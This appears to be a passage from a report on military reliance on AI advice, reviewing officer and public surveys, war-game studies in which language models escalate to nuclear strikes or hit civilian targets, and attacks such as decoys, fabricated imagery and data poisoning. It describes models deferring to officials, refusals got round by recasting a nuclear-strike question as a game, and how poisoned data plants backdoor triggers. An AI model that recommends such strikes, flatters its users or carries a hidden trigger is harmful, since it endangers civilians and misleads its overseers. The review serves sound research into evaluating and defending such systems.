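Surveys of officers mostly find conditional support for AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior posts. He used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge imaginary systems with varying features, to work out which features affect trust. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) writes that service members' trust depends on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and the regulations that govern it. Service members also doubted the merits of working with such machines in a war against a major power.

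Officers may nevertheless approve AI systems they distrust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls this a serious problem. It might be healthy if the officer who distrusts a system also checks its output. It is more worrying when a senior officer approves a doubtful system and leaves the checking to a junior analyst who assumes that approval means the system works.

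*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys from 2023 and 2025 of students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course. The students strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stayed "on the loop", meaning that a person could intervene but the system would not need their approval.

The public makes a similar distinction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7. The uses included finding supply routes in satellite images, identifying targets for air strikes, and a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least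 support in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain.

General opinions about AI best predicted support for its military use. Each additional point of belief in AI's benefits to society went with 0.45 points more support, and each additional point of willingness to use military force went with 0.17 points more. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they feared that rivals would have it. People who morally opposed machines making life-and-death decisions were almost as supportive of the six uses taken together as other people were, but less supportive of the fully autonomous one. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support. Jungherr and colleagues asked their questions a month before the strike on Minab, so opinions on target selection may have changed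 since.

Officers and the public accept a great deal of military AI as long as a person stays involved, but the surveys don't cover what information that person can see or how much time they have to decide. Most of Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot's random advice, even though they made every final decision themselves.

Opinions about AI are also a poor guide to how people use it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing. Yet in the aircraft test, AI advice changed the cadets' minds about as often as human advice did. A ministry therefore could not rely on a questionnaire to identify reviewers who will trust a system too much. The German soldiers said that the tool would speed up analysis, but the experiment did not test this because everyone had the same half-hour.

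### Which remedies work

A popular proposal is to ask people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in both the aircraft and the robot experiments did this, but it is not enough, since most of Holbrook's participants still reversed themselves. Neither experiment shows how much it helps, because neither included a group that saw the advice first. Holbrook and colleagues cite better evidence from a study of meal planning by Buçinca and colleagues, in which measures that made people think harder reduced their overtrust in AI. They suggest a compulsory pause before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. With a record of first judgements, a headquarters could also count how often the software changed people's minds and check whether the changes were improvements.

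Explanations of machine advice have mixed effects. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study that found strong algorithm aversion in military decisions, particularly when many civilians might be harmed, and less aversion when the system provided explanations. Reducing aversion is an improvement only if the advice is sound. According to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

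Showing sources looks more promising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered factual questions with ChatGPT's help. Explanations did more than sources to make them accept correct answers, but sources also made them less likely to accept wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A tool that hides contradictions to produce a fluent summary would therefore remove a useful warning.

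Seeing a model's stated confidence often makes people surer of themselves, though in theory it should tell them when to be careful. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people. Among those who saw a model's answer and its confidence, accuracy rose from 62 to 70 per cent, but confidence in their own answers rose further, from 69 to 85 per cent, so they became more overconfident.

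Wording has a similar effect. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65 per cent of answers phrased with confidence. Multiplying such a reliance rate by how often a model is confidently wrong gives the chance that somebody relies on a confident error, which was nearly 10 per cent for GPT-4o and 40 per cent for a small Llama model. Both models are now old, but a ministry could make the same calculation for any tool it is thinking of buying.

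Training has the widest support but surprisingly little direct evidence behind it. The West Point comparison is encouraging, but the cadets differed from the civilians in too many other ways to credit training for the result. The nine-country study gives a reason to worry about short courses, since people with a little AI background followed the machine more than people with none. The study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, so it cannot prove that a brief introduction does harm. It does suggest that after a course, an army should test how its staff respond to wrong advice, not just ask whether they feel more confident.

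Of these remedies, I would expect access to sources to help most in targeting, because it gives a reviewer something to check.

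## Tests of language models as advisers in simulated crises

Even a careful reviewer depends on the quality of the advice she receives. Researchers have studied the advice of language models mainly through war games, in which players choose actions for countries in a crisis and a set of rules determines the results. In most of these tests a model plays a country's leader, and in a few it advises one. The games are easy to repeat and harm no one, but they rarely have right answers to score a model against.

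### Two studies from 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had a single model play all eight countries over 14 simulated days. The countries were named after colours, and some had conflicting goals. Each day, every country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. A second model then summarised the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation with five models and three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack and no conflict.

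All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began peacefully. Countries tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases one launched a nuclear weapon. The models acted without human supervision, so the game tested them more as commanders than as advisers. Rivera and colleagues think the results matter for advice too, because officials may come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought.

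Since no people played, the game could not show whether people would have escalated less. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared people with language models in *Human vs. Machine*. They asked 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, to recommend an American response to a crisis near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game.

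GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The designers deliberately wrote a game with no best move, so this does not make the more capable models' advice worse.

All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Later papers tend to mention only the models' aggression. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the instructions, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though these priorities included avoiding escalation. This was perhaps because the first priority was to protect American lives.

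Lamparth and colleagues found that describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the teams' choices, and that the teams' discussions kept up a "farcical harmony". A headquarters that asks one model to simulate a debate among six advisers may therefore get the same opinion from all of them.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

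In each turn, a model first reflects on the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility, then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it chooses a public signal of what it intends to do and a private action, which may be different. Both sides act at the same time, choosing from 30 options that range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models see only descriptions of the options, but the program gives each option a value between −95 and 1,000 and awards territory to whichever side escalated further. A large enough lead in territory wins the game.

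The game also has accidents. A nuclear-level move has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than the model chose, and only the side that made the move knows it was an accident.

In one game, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns against Gemini. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional offensive. On turn 19 it chose several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini had forecast an all-out conventional attack. The game's accident rule then escalated GPT-5.2's strikes to full nuclear war.

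In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side escalated to a limited nuclear strike or a higher step on the scale. The scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike, so a game could count towards this figure without anyone using a nuclear weapon. Full nuclear war broke out in three games. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, by the fourth turn, and GPT-5.2 reached it by accident in the other two.

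The models never chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which included a ceasefire proposal and purely symbolic gestures. The most peaceful move they made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines had the most striking effect. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and twelve had a fixed end after 12 to 20 turns. The results below exclude games that models played against themselves.

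| | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 (100%) | 2–4 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 (0%) | 6–2 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 (25%) | 3–5 (38%) |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back and its opponents took advantage. In games with a deadline, its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning). Claude escalated about as far in both kinds of game but did not predict the change in GPT-5.2.

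The numbers are small. If Claude's eight wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, the chance that all six games without a deadline would be wins is

C(8, 6) ÷ C(12, 6) = 28 ÷ 924,

or about 3 per cent, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* games from *n*. The chance that GPT-5.2 would lose all four of its games without a deadline is also about 3 per cent. These are not two independent pieces of evidence, since three of Claude's losses under a deadline were wins for GPT-5.2.

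*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) supports the finding with a separate experiment of 320 games played by four models. War broke out in 65 per cent of the ordinary games and in every game in which the models knew that play would stop after ten periods. Game theorists would expect this, because players hold back to protect future cooperation. In the last period there is none left to protect, and a player who expects an attack in the tenth period has less reason to hold back in the ninth. Letting the models communicate cut the share of games with war to 42.5 per cent.

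An official who types "we have until midnight" into a prompt could therefore get different advice than a colleague who leaves out the deadline does. Real crises involve many deadlines, often ones that governments set themselves and could extend.

### How Payne's rules encouraged escalation

The figures on nuclear use are weaker evidence of the models' general tendencies than the headline suggests, because the game's rules and scenarios favor escalation. The side that escalates further gains territory, so a player who makes a concession while the other side attacks automatically loses ground. The rules also count damage to armed forces but not civilian deaths. In one scenario, players are told that backing down will make allies defect, and in another that success requires "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent is ready.

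Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The prompts alone could explain the second possibility, since several included this warning. People playing by the same rules might also have resorted to nuclear weapons, but the tournament had no human players for comparison.

The deadline games also used different stories, as Payne acknowledges. In two of the four, the player's state or government faced destruction. But one was a race for mineral deposits in which nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 still peaked between 450 and 725 in that story, compared with at most 450 in games without a deadline, so the deadline probably had some effect of its own.

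### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing advice. They work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that builds planning software for the Pentagon. They tell each model that it is an adviser on nuclear decisions and must recommend exactly one of the listed options.

Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis or war, and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme and building nuclear weapons of one's own. Inserting the names of real countries and some additional sentences produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which gives

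9,514 × 8 × 5 = 380,560 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, made by Zhipu. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Recommendations to use a nuclear weapon made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

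The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added sentences did. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect bias or real differences in doctrine. Some models cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first, for example, as a competent adviser to China should.

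Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it advised against joining arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Almost every answer from every model advised countries not to build nuclear weapons. A ministry would learn little about a model's advice on treaties from a test about missile strikes.

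### What someone who asks once cannot see

All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 per cent of prompts and Gemini on 13 per cent.

One prompt describes a war in which Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal and some people are calling for a high-yield nuclear strike. In the answer Jensen and colleagues print, Gemini rejects a nuclear first strike as disproportionate and conventional responses as too weak, and recommends threatening to use nuclear weapons. The reasoning is orderly and sounds settled, but an official who had asked only once could not know whether the next four answers would agree.

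For another prompt, the researchers give the results of all five runs. Llama recommended threatening conventional force four times and using it once. Suppose those proportions hold in general. One official in five would then receive advice to attack, and two officials who asked separately would get different advice with a probability of

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

If a model gives one answer 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent of the time, two people who type the same words into it may get different answers, and each might think the other had misread the situation. Someone who asked *n* times would see the rarer answer at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which first exceeds 95 per cent at 14 attempts.

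Software could automatically ask the model the same question 14 times, which would take very little time, and show the officer how the answers split. If three of the 14 answers recommended attacking, she would know that the model's recommendation is unstable and that she should read the reasons on both sides. The split would not mean that attacking has a 21 per cent chance of being right.

Engineers can remove the disagreement by lowering a model's "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replayed the peaceful version of Rivera's game with one small model from the French company Mistral. Cutting the temperature from 1 to almost zero reduced the average escalation score by 48 per cent and made the games more alike. This is useful if an army wants predictable software. But if an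 officer receives the same answer 14 times at low temperature, the agreement mostly reflects the low setting, and slightly different wording might still produce another answer. Consistent advice can also be dangerous. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, and it recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

### Civilian targets in simulated air wars

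Escalation scores do not show whom an attack would kill. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera's game to find out which targets models choose. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 air wars, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each game, six countries took up to three actions each per turn for 14 turns. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

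The study has four measures:

- The *civilian target rate* is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per game. Anything above zero suggests a breach of the legal rule that attackers must distinguish between civilian and military objects.
- The *dual-use target rate* is the same average for dual-use targets. These strikes may be lawful, but they require a judgement about proportionality.
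- The *mean simulated non-combatant casualty value* is the average number of civilian casualties to expect from each civilian or dual-use strike.
- The *maximum* version takes the most harmful strike in each game and averages these across games.

Drinkall estimated casualties of 5 for a strike on a bridge, 10 for a power station and 210 for a hospital, based on three real attacks on each kind of target. A game with one strike on each would have a mean of 75 casualties per strike and a maximum of 210.

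| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with any civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per game | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per game | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Llama clearly struck civilian targets more often than Gemini, but the other differences in the number of strikes could be due to chance. Across all three models, the mean expected casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the wars to 27.7 in the last five.

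The percentages in the first row make attacks on civilian targets seem more common than they were, because a game counts if any of the six countries strikes a single civilian target. With three actions each per turn over 14 turns, the six countries could take 252 actions. A player choosing at random would hit about 42 civilian targets, while Llama hit fewer than four. The models mostly avoided these targets, but an army cannot accept an adviser that even occasionally proposes bombing a hospital.

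Drinkall concedes that a menu on which half the options were strikes may have encouraged attacks, and the study has no human players for comparison. Its greater limitation for targeting is that the menu correctly identified every target, including the hospital that a model could choose to strike. In Minab, the file reportedly described the school as a military site, so a model with a perfect record in this game could still have recommended striking the school.

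### Guessing and telling users what they want to hear

Advisers can also mislead by guessing when they lack information or by agreeing with whoever is asking. None of these games was designed to measure either habit, so they offer only indirect evidence.

Multiple-choice tests more or less require guessing. In the nuclear benchmark, models cannot ask for more intelligence or answer "it depends". When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the firm refusals to cooperate in the main test therefore probably occurred because models lacked this option.

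Payne's tournament is more revealing because each forecast could be checked against the opponent's move one step later. Payne counts a forecast as exact if it falls within 50 points of that move, and by that standard Claude was right 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 per cent and Gemini 51 per cent. The standard is generous because all conventional moves lie between 3 and 100 points. A forecast of limited sanctions (20) would count as exact even if the opponent sent in ground troops (70). Between 6 and 11 per cent of forecasts were at least 200 points too low, and some of these errors led the model to lose the game.

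The models' caveats did little to prevent mistakes. Before one decisive attack, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat. Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks" of escalation, but threatened the enemy's cities in the same turn. Staff officers should not assume that a model's recommendation takes into account the warnings in its analysis.

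The evidence on flattery is weaker. Some versions of the benchmark's escalation prompts included additional sentences that described a threat to the nation's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, often by noting that some officials wanted one. With these sentences, DeepSeek chose a nuclear option 8.3 percentage points more often, GPT-5.2 4.2 points and GLM 4.1 points. The other five models showed no significant increase. It is unclear whether the three models deferred to the officials or reacted to a more serious threat, because the additional sentences always appeared together.

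A ministry could run a better-controlled test before buying a tool. It would tell the model in half of the runs that the commander favours an attack and in the other half that the commander prefers to wait, then count how often the recommendation matches the commander's preference. It could do the same with estimates of civilian deaths.

Models respond to what users ask them to think about. Elbaum and Panter told the Mistral model to write private notes on de-escalation before each move, and the average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Asking it to balance objectives against risks lowered the score by 28 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are "premature". But their score does not measure whether any country achieved its aims, and a user who mentions resolve may make the model more aggressive. Whoever writes the standing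 instructions for such a tool is therefore making policy and should have the authority to do so.

### Restraint and skill

Some models advise restraint even when a game rewards attacking. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country in the last round of a contest over resources. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality.

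Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch in 90 per cent of runs when its side would otherwise lose, but never when the sides were level or its side was winning. Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom recommended a launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs when the sides were level and 40 per cent when its side was already winning. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and three other models recommended a launch in most runs, whatever the situation. Their advice was the best under the rules of the game, though it was the worst by almost any other standard.

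Touchent also found that Sonnet's restraint depended on language. With the prompt in Japanese, Sonnet no longer recommended a launch when its side was winning. With the English prompt, an instruction to reason in English raised the rate of launch recommendations from 40 to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese lowered it to 37. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. Whatever the cause, an instruction about language should not determine whether an adviser recommends destroying a country. Refusals are also weak protection, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike but answered when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game.

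Language models can use cooperative language while choosing harsher actions. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options as teams of students in four crisis exercises, on subjects from Taiwan to an American wildfire. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, yet all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. An officer who judged the advice by its tone might miss the change.

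In the first round, models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about the same as the 17 to 33 per cent expected from choosing at random among the three to six options for each question. This is a reason not to use the models as stand-ins for human players, but it does not show that their choices were worse, since the students were not experts and nobody knows which actions would have worked.

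AI systems have beaten people at strategy games that keep score. Payne cites a 2021 program that played better than humans at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and war, in a version where players could not talk. A 2022 system matched human players in the version with negotiation, although Rivera and colleagues point out that much of its planning came from a separate algorithm rather than the language model. In intelligence work, the German soldiers who used an AI search tool did better mainly on questions with short factual answers. The best evidence for AI advice therefore comes from tasks where someone can check the answer, which is not possible for a question such as whether to threaten a nuclear power.

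### From a game to real advice

The three nuclear tests from 2026 all included GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Test | Role | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear rival | Reached the level of a nuclear strike in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leader | A fixed last turn | Reached that level in every game |
| Touchent | Adviser | Last round, and the enemy cannot retaliate | Recommended a launch in 93–100% of runs |
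| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | 76 varied crises involving real countries | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a game in Payne's tournament involves many decisions and a benchmark answer only one. Still, the same model can look cautious or reckless depending on the rules, the options and the story, so whether GPT-5.2 looks hawkish or dovish in a single test depends as much on the test as on the model.

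The two tests in which the model was an adviser gave almost opposite results, so the difference between leading and advising does not explain the contrast. The difference still matters, because a leader's move takes effect at once, while advice goes to a person who can reject it, ask what it rests on or request another option. Good advisers also rarely just choose from a fixed list. They might propose talks backed by a show of force, name the condition that would change their minds, or admit that they need better intelligence. Multiple-choice tests leave out most of this, and with it much of what would make the advice useful or harmful. The experiments with cadets and civilians are not very reassuring about whether a person would notice bad advice.

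The lack of right answers is harder to fix. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in one of Payne's scenarios, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. One side slowly lost territory, which the scoring treats as a defeat, but many governments would accept that loss if the alternative were nuclear war. Researchers could at least put the same questions to a wide range of human experts, as Jensen and colleagues recommend. Even if the experts disagreed, a ministry would learn whether a model's advice was something none of them would consider.

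Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest. However, the sensitivity to wording and circumstances appeared in the models of both 2024 and 2026. Military versions come with their own instructions, documents and additional training, any of which could make them behave better or worse than the commercial products.

A ministry would therefore need to test the system it plans to use, with the prompts its staff will write, and run each prompt many times. Such a test is better at ruling a tool out than at approving one. If a tool recommends a threat in one run and a strike in another from the same facts, it is unfit to advise on that question, whichever answer is right. A tool that gives consistent, moderate answers in a thousand invented crises has passed a useful test, but the next real crisis may include a deadline, an ultimatum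 or a false report that none of the invented ones contained.

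## Attacks on AI advice and tests of the defences

An enemy has good reason to supply false reports. Nobody tried to corrupt the models' advice in the simulated crises, but armies study their opponents' tools and look for ways to mislead or disable them. An opponent can deceive the sensors, corrupt the data that a system learns from or looks up, overwhelm people with fabricated evidence, or cut off access to computers and networks. There are examples from recent wars of all of these except corrupted data, for which the evidence comes from laboratories.

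### Deceiving sensors

An image recognition program may fail to detect soldiers who don't resemble its training pictures, and a convincing dummy missile launcher may attract a strike. Neither trick requires access to the software.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed a system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Marines spent six days walking in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch it undetected, and all eight succeeded, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

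The story comes from a DARPA official, who told it to the defence analyst Paul Scharre for a 2023 book. Eight attempts are too few to measure how well the system worked. A detector that caught 31 per cent of such attempts would still miss eight in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05. The Marines also knew what they were facing, and Scharre warned that the trial didn't show what AI could do even by 2023. But systems can still fail for the same reason. This one had learned from people walking, so it did not recognise a person doing a somersault. Engineers can add somersaults to the training data, but they can't include every trick that people will think of.

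Decoys can make a program or an analyst identify a target that isn't there. Ynetnews' *Not just missiles and jets* reports that Iran set up false launch sites in the desert during the 2026 war, with dummy launchers that looked real to radar satellites. It cites American press reports that Israeli and American aircraft struck such sites more than once. If so, the reports don't show whether the dummies fooled a program, an analyst or both. Confirmed cases are scarce. Social media users guessed that an Iranian helicopter in an Israeli strike video was a decoy, but SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* notes that no official has confirmed this. Another popular story claimed that American forces had bombed pictures of jets that Iranians had painted on an airbase. Islam's *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* found that the image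 had been made with Google's AI tools.

Decoys can defeat even an accurate program. Suppose there are 50 real launchers and 50 dummies that look identical to them, and the program recognises 90 per cent of launcher shapes. It flags 45 of each, so half of its recommendations are wrong, yet it would score 90 per cent in a test that used only real launchers. A sensor that detects something the dummies lack, such as radio traffic, might help, but a second camera would not help much.

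### Corrupting the data

To poison the data, an attacker needs a way in, perhaps through public web pages or a supplier's files. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular word or a mark in an image. Without the trigger the system behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests. If a tool searches stored documents, an opponent can attack it without altering the model, by planting a false report that the model may find and summarise along with the true ones. Similarly, an intruder who changed one entry in a target database could cause an error like the one at Minab, where the record was merely out of date.

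Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, cite an earlier study by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of very different sizes, however much clean data there was. If those 250 were among a million documents, an inspector who read 1,000 at random would have a 22 per cent chance of opening at least one of them, and would then have to recognise it as poisoned.

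Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean training data can activate poisoned data that had no visible effect on its own. They told a small language model always to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

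Their explanation is statistical. In every poisoned example, the task of continuing a list appears together with the name Michael, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, because that requires a smaller adjustment, and the link stays hidden in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists. Clean examples contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In the researchers' simplified formula, the share of the unwanted behaviour that appears in conversation when someone uses the trigger is

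*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give

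1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03,

and 100,000 closely matching clean lists raise this to

1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) = 0.76.

These are close to the measured 0 and 72 per cent, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match doesn't confirm the theory.

Another of their experiments is closer to targeting. They put a white patch on images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training on 500 of these, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, a small program misread 9.8 per cent of those four digits as 7s when they carried the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. The program almost never made this mistake without the patch. A military equivalent would be a mark on a roof that makes a program mislabel the building.

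A digit reader is very different from a targeting system, however, and the only other models Clarke and colleagues tested were two small language models. They gave existing models extra training and did not test models built from scratch. They also controlled all the data, whereas an enemy would have to get poisoned examples into the training data, hope that the army mixed them with suitable clean data, and make the trigger appear at the right moment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list poisoning among the failures that researchers have seen in experiments and that could plausibly affect military systems.

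### Fabricated evidence

Fabricated evidence can mislead people directly and can also reach software that draws on social media, such as Palantir's MetaConstellation. Early in the war with Iran, the *Tehran Times*, a state-linked newspaper, posted satellite images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. The post drew over 950,000 views. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the pictures actually showed an American naval base in Bahrain, and that the "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, including the positions of the vehicles. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reported that the "after" picture contained a hidden watermark showing that Google's AI had generated at least part of it.

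But Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images show damage there. An analyst who concluded that the base was intact because the image was forged would also have been wrong. Ynetnews reports that Iranians also used AI to remove real damage from satellite images of their own airbases.

People also fabricate evidence against genuine pictures. On 1 March an Iranian photographer, Erfan Kouchari, took pictures after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. A social media user posted "heatmaps" that supposedly proved AI had generated the pictures. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) consulted two specialists, who found that the heatmaps did not look like real forensic ones. A second photographer's pictures of the same scene, taken seconds later from another position, are much better evidence than a heatmap, although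 both men worked for the same agency.

Some forgers work for governments. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Russian operators had used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (NPR, 2026) reports that operators told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories and that one story had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. The operators had a motive to exaggerate, but OpenAI investigated and found that stories in established media seemed to have reached more people than fake social media accounts did.

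These forgeries mostly reached the public, and none of the cases shows a commander or a targeting tool acting on one. In a headquarters, the first effect might be more work. Suppose 1,000 images arrive, 100 of them fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the genuine images. It flags 90 fakes and 90 genuine images. At ten minutes each, one person would need 30 hours to check them all, by which time the target may have moved. Genuine images for comparison can also be hard to get. During the war, many commercial satellite companies limited public access to their best pictures to prevent their use in targeting, and forgeries circulated in their place.

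### Cutting off computers and networks

An AI tool that runs in a distant data centre stops giving advice when the data centre or the connection fails. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region suffered outages. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted because of its possible military role. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026, in *Fortune*) reported that the US military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Claude for some intelligence work, but that it is unknown whether the strikes affected any of this. American forces went on to hit thousands of targets within weeks, so the drone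 attacks did not cripple their targeting.

Amazon divides each region into zones so that one can take over if another fails. This works well against a fire or a power cut, but an enemy can attack several zones at once. Two of the three zones in the Emirates went down together. In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of them, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy.

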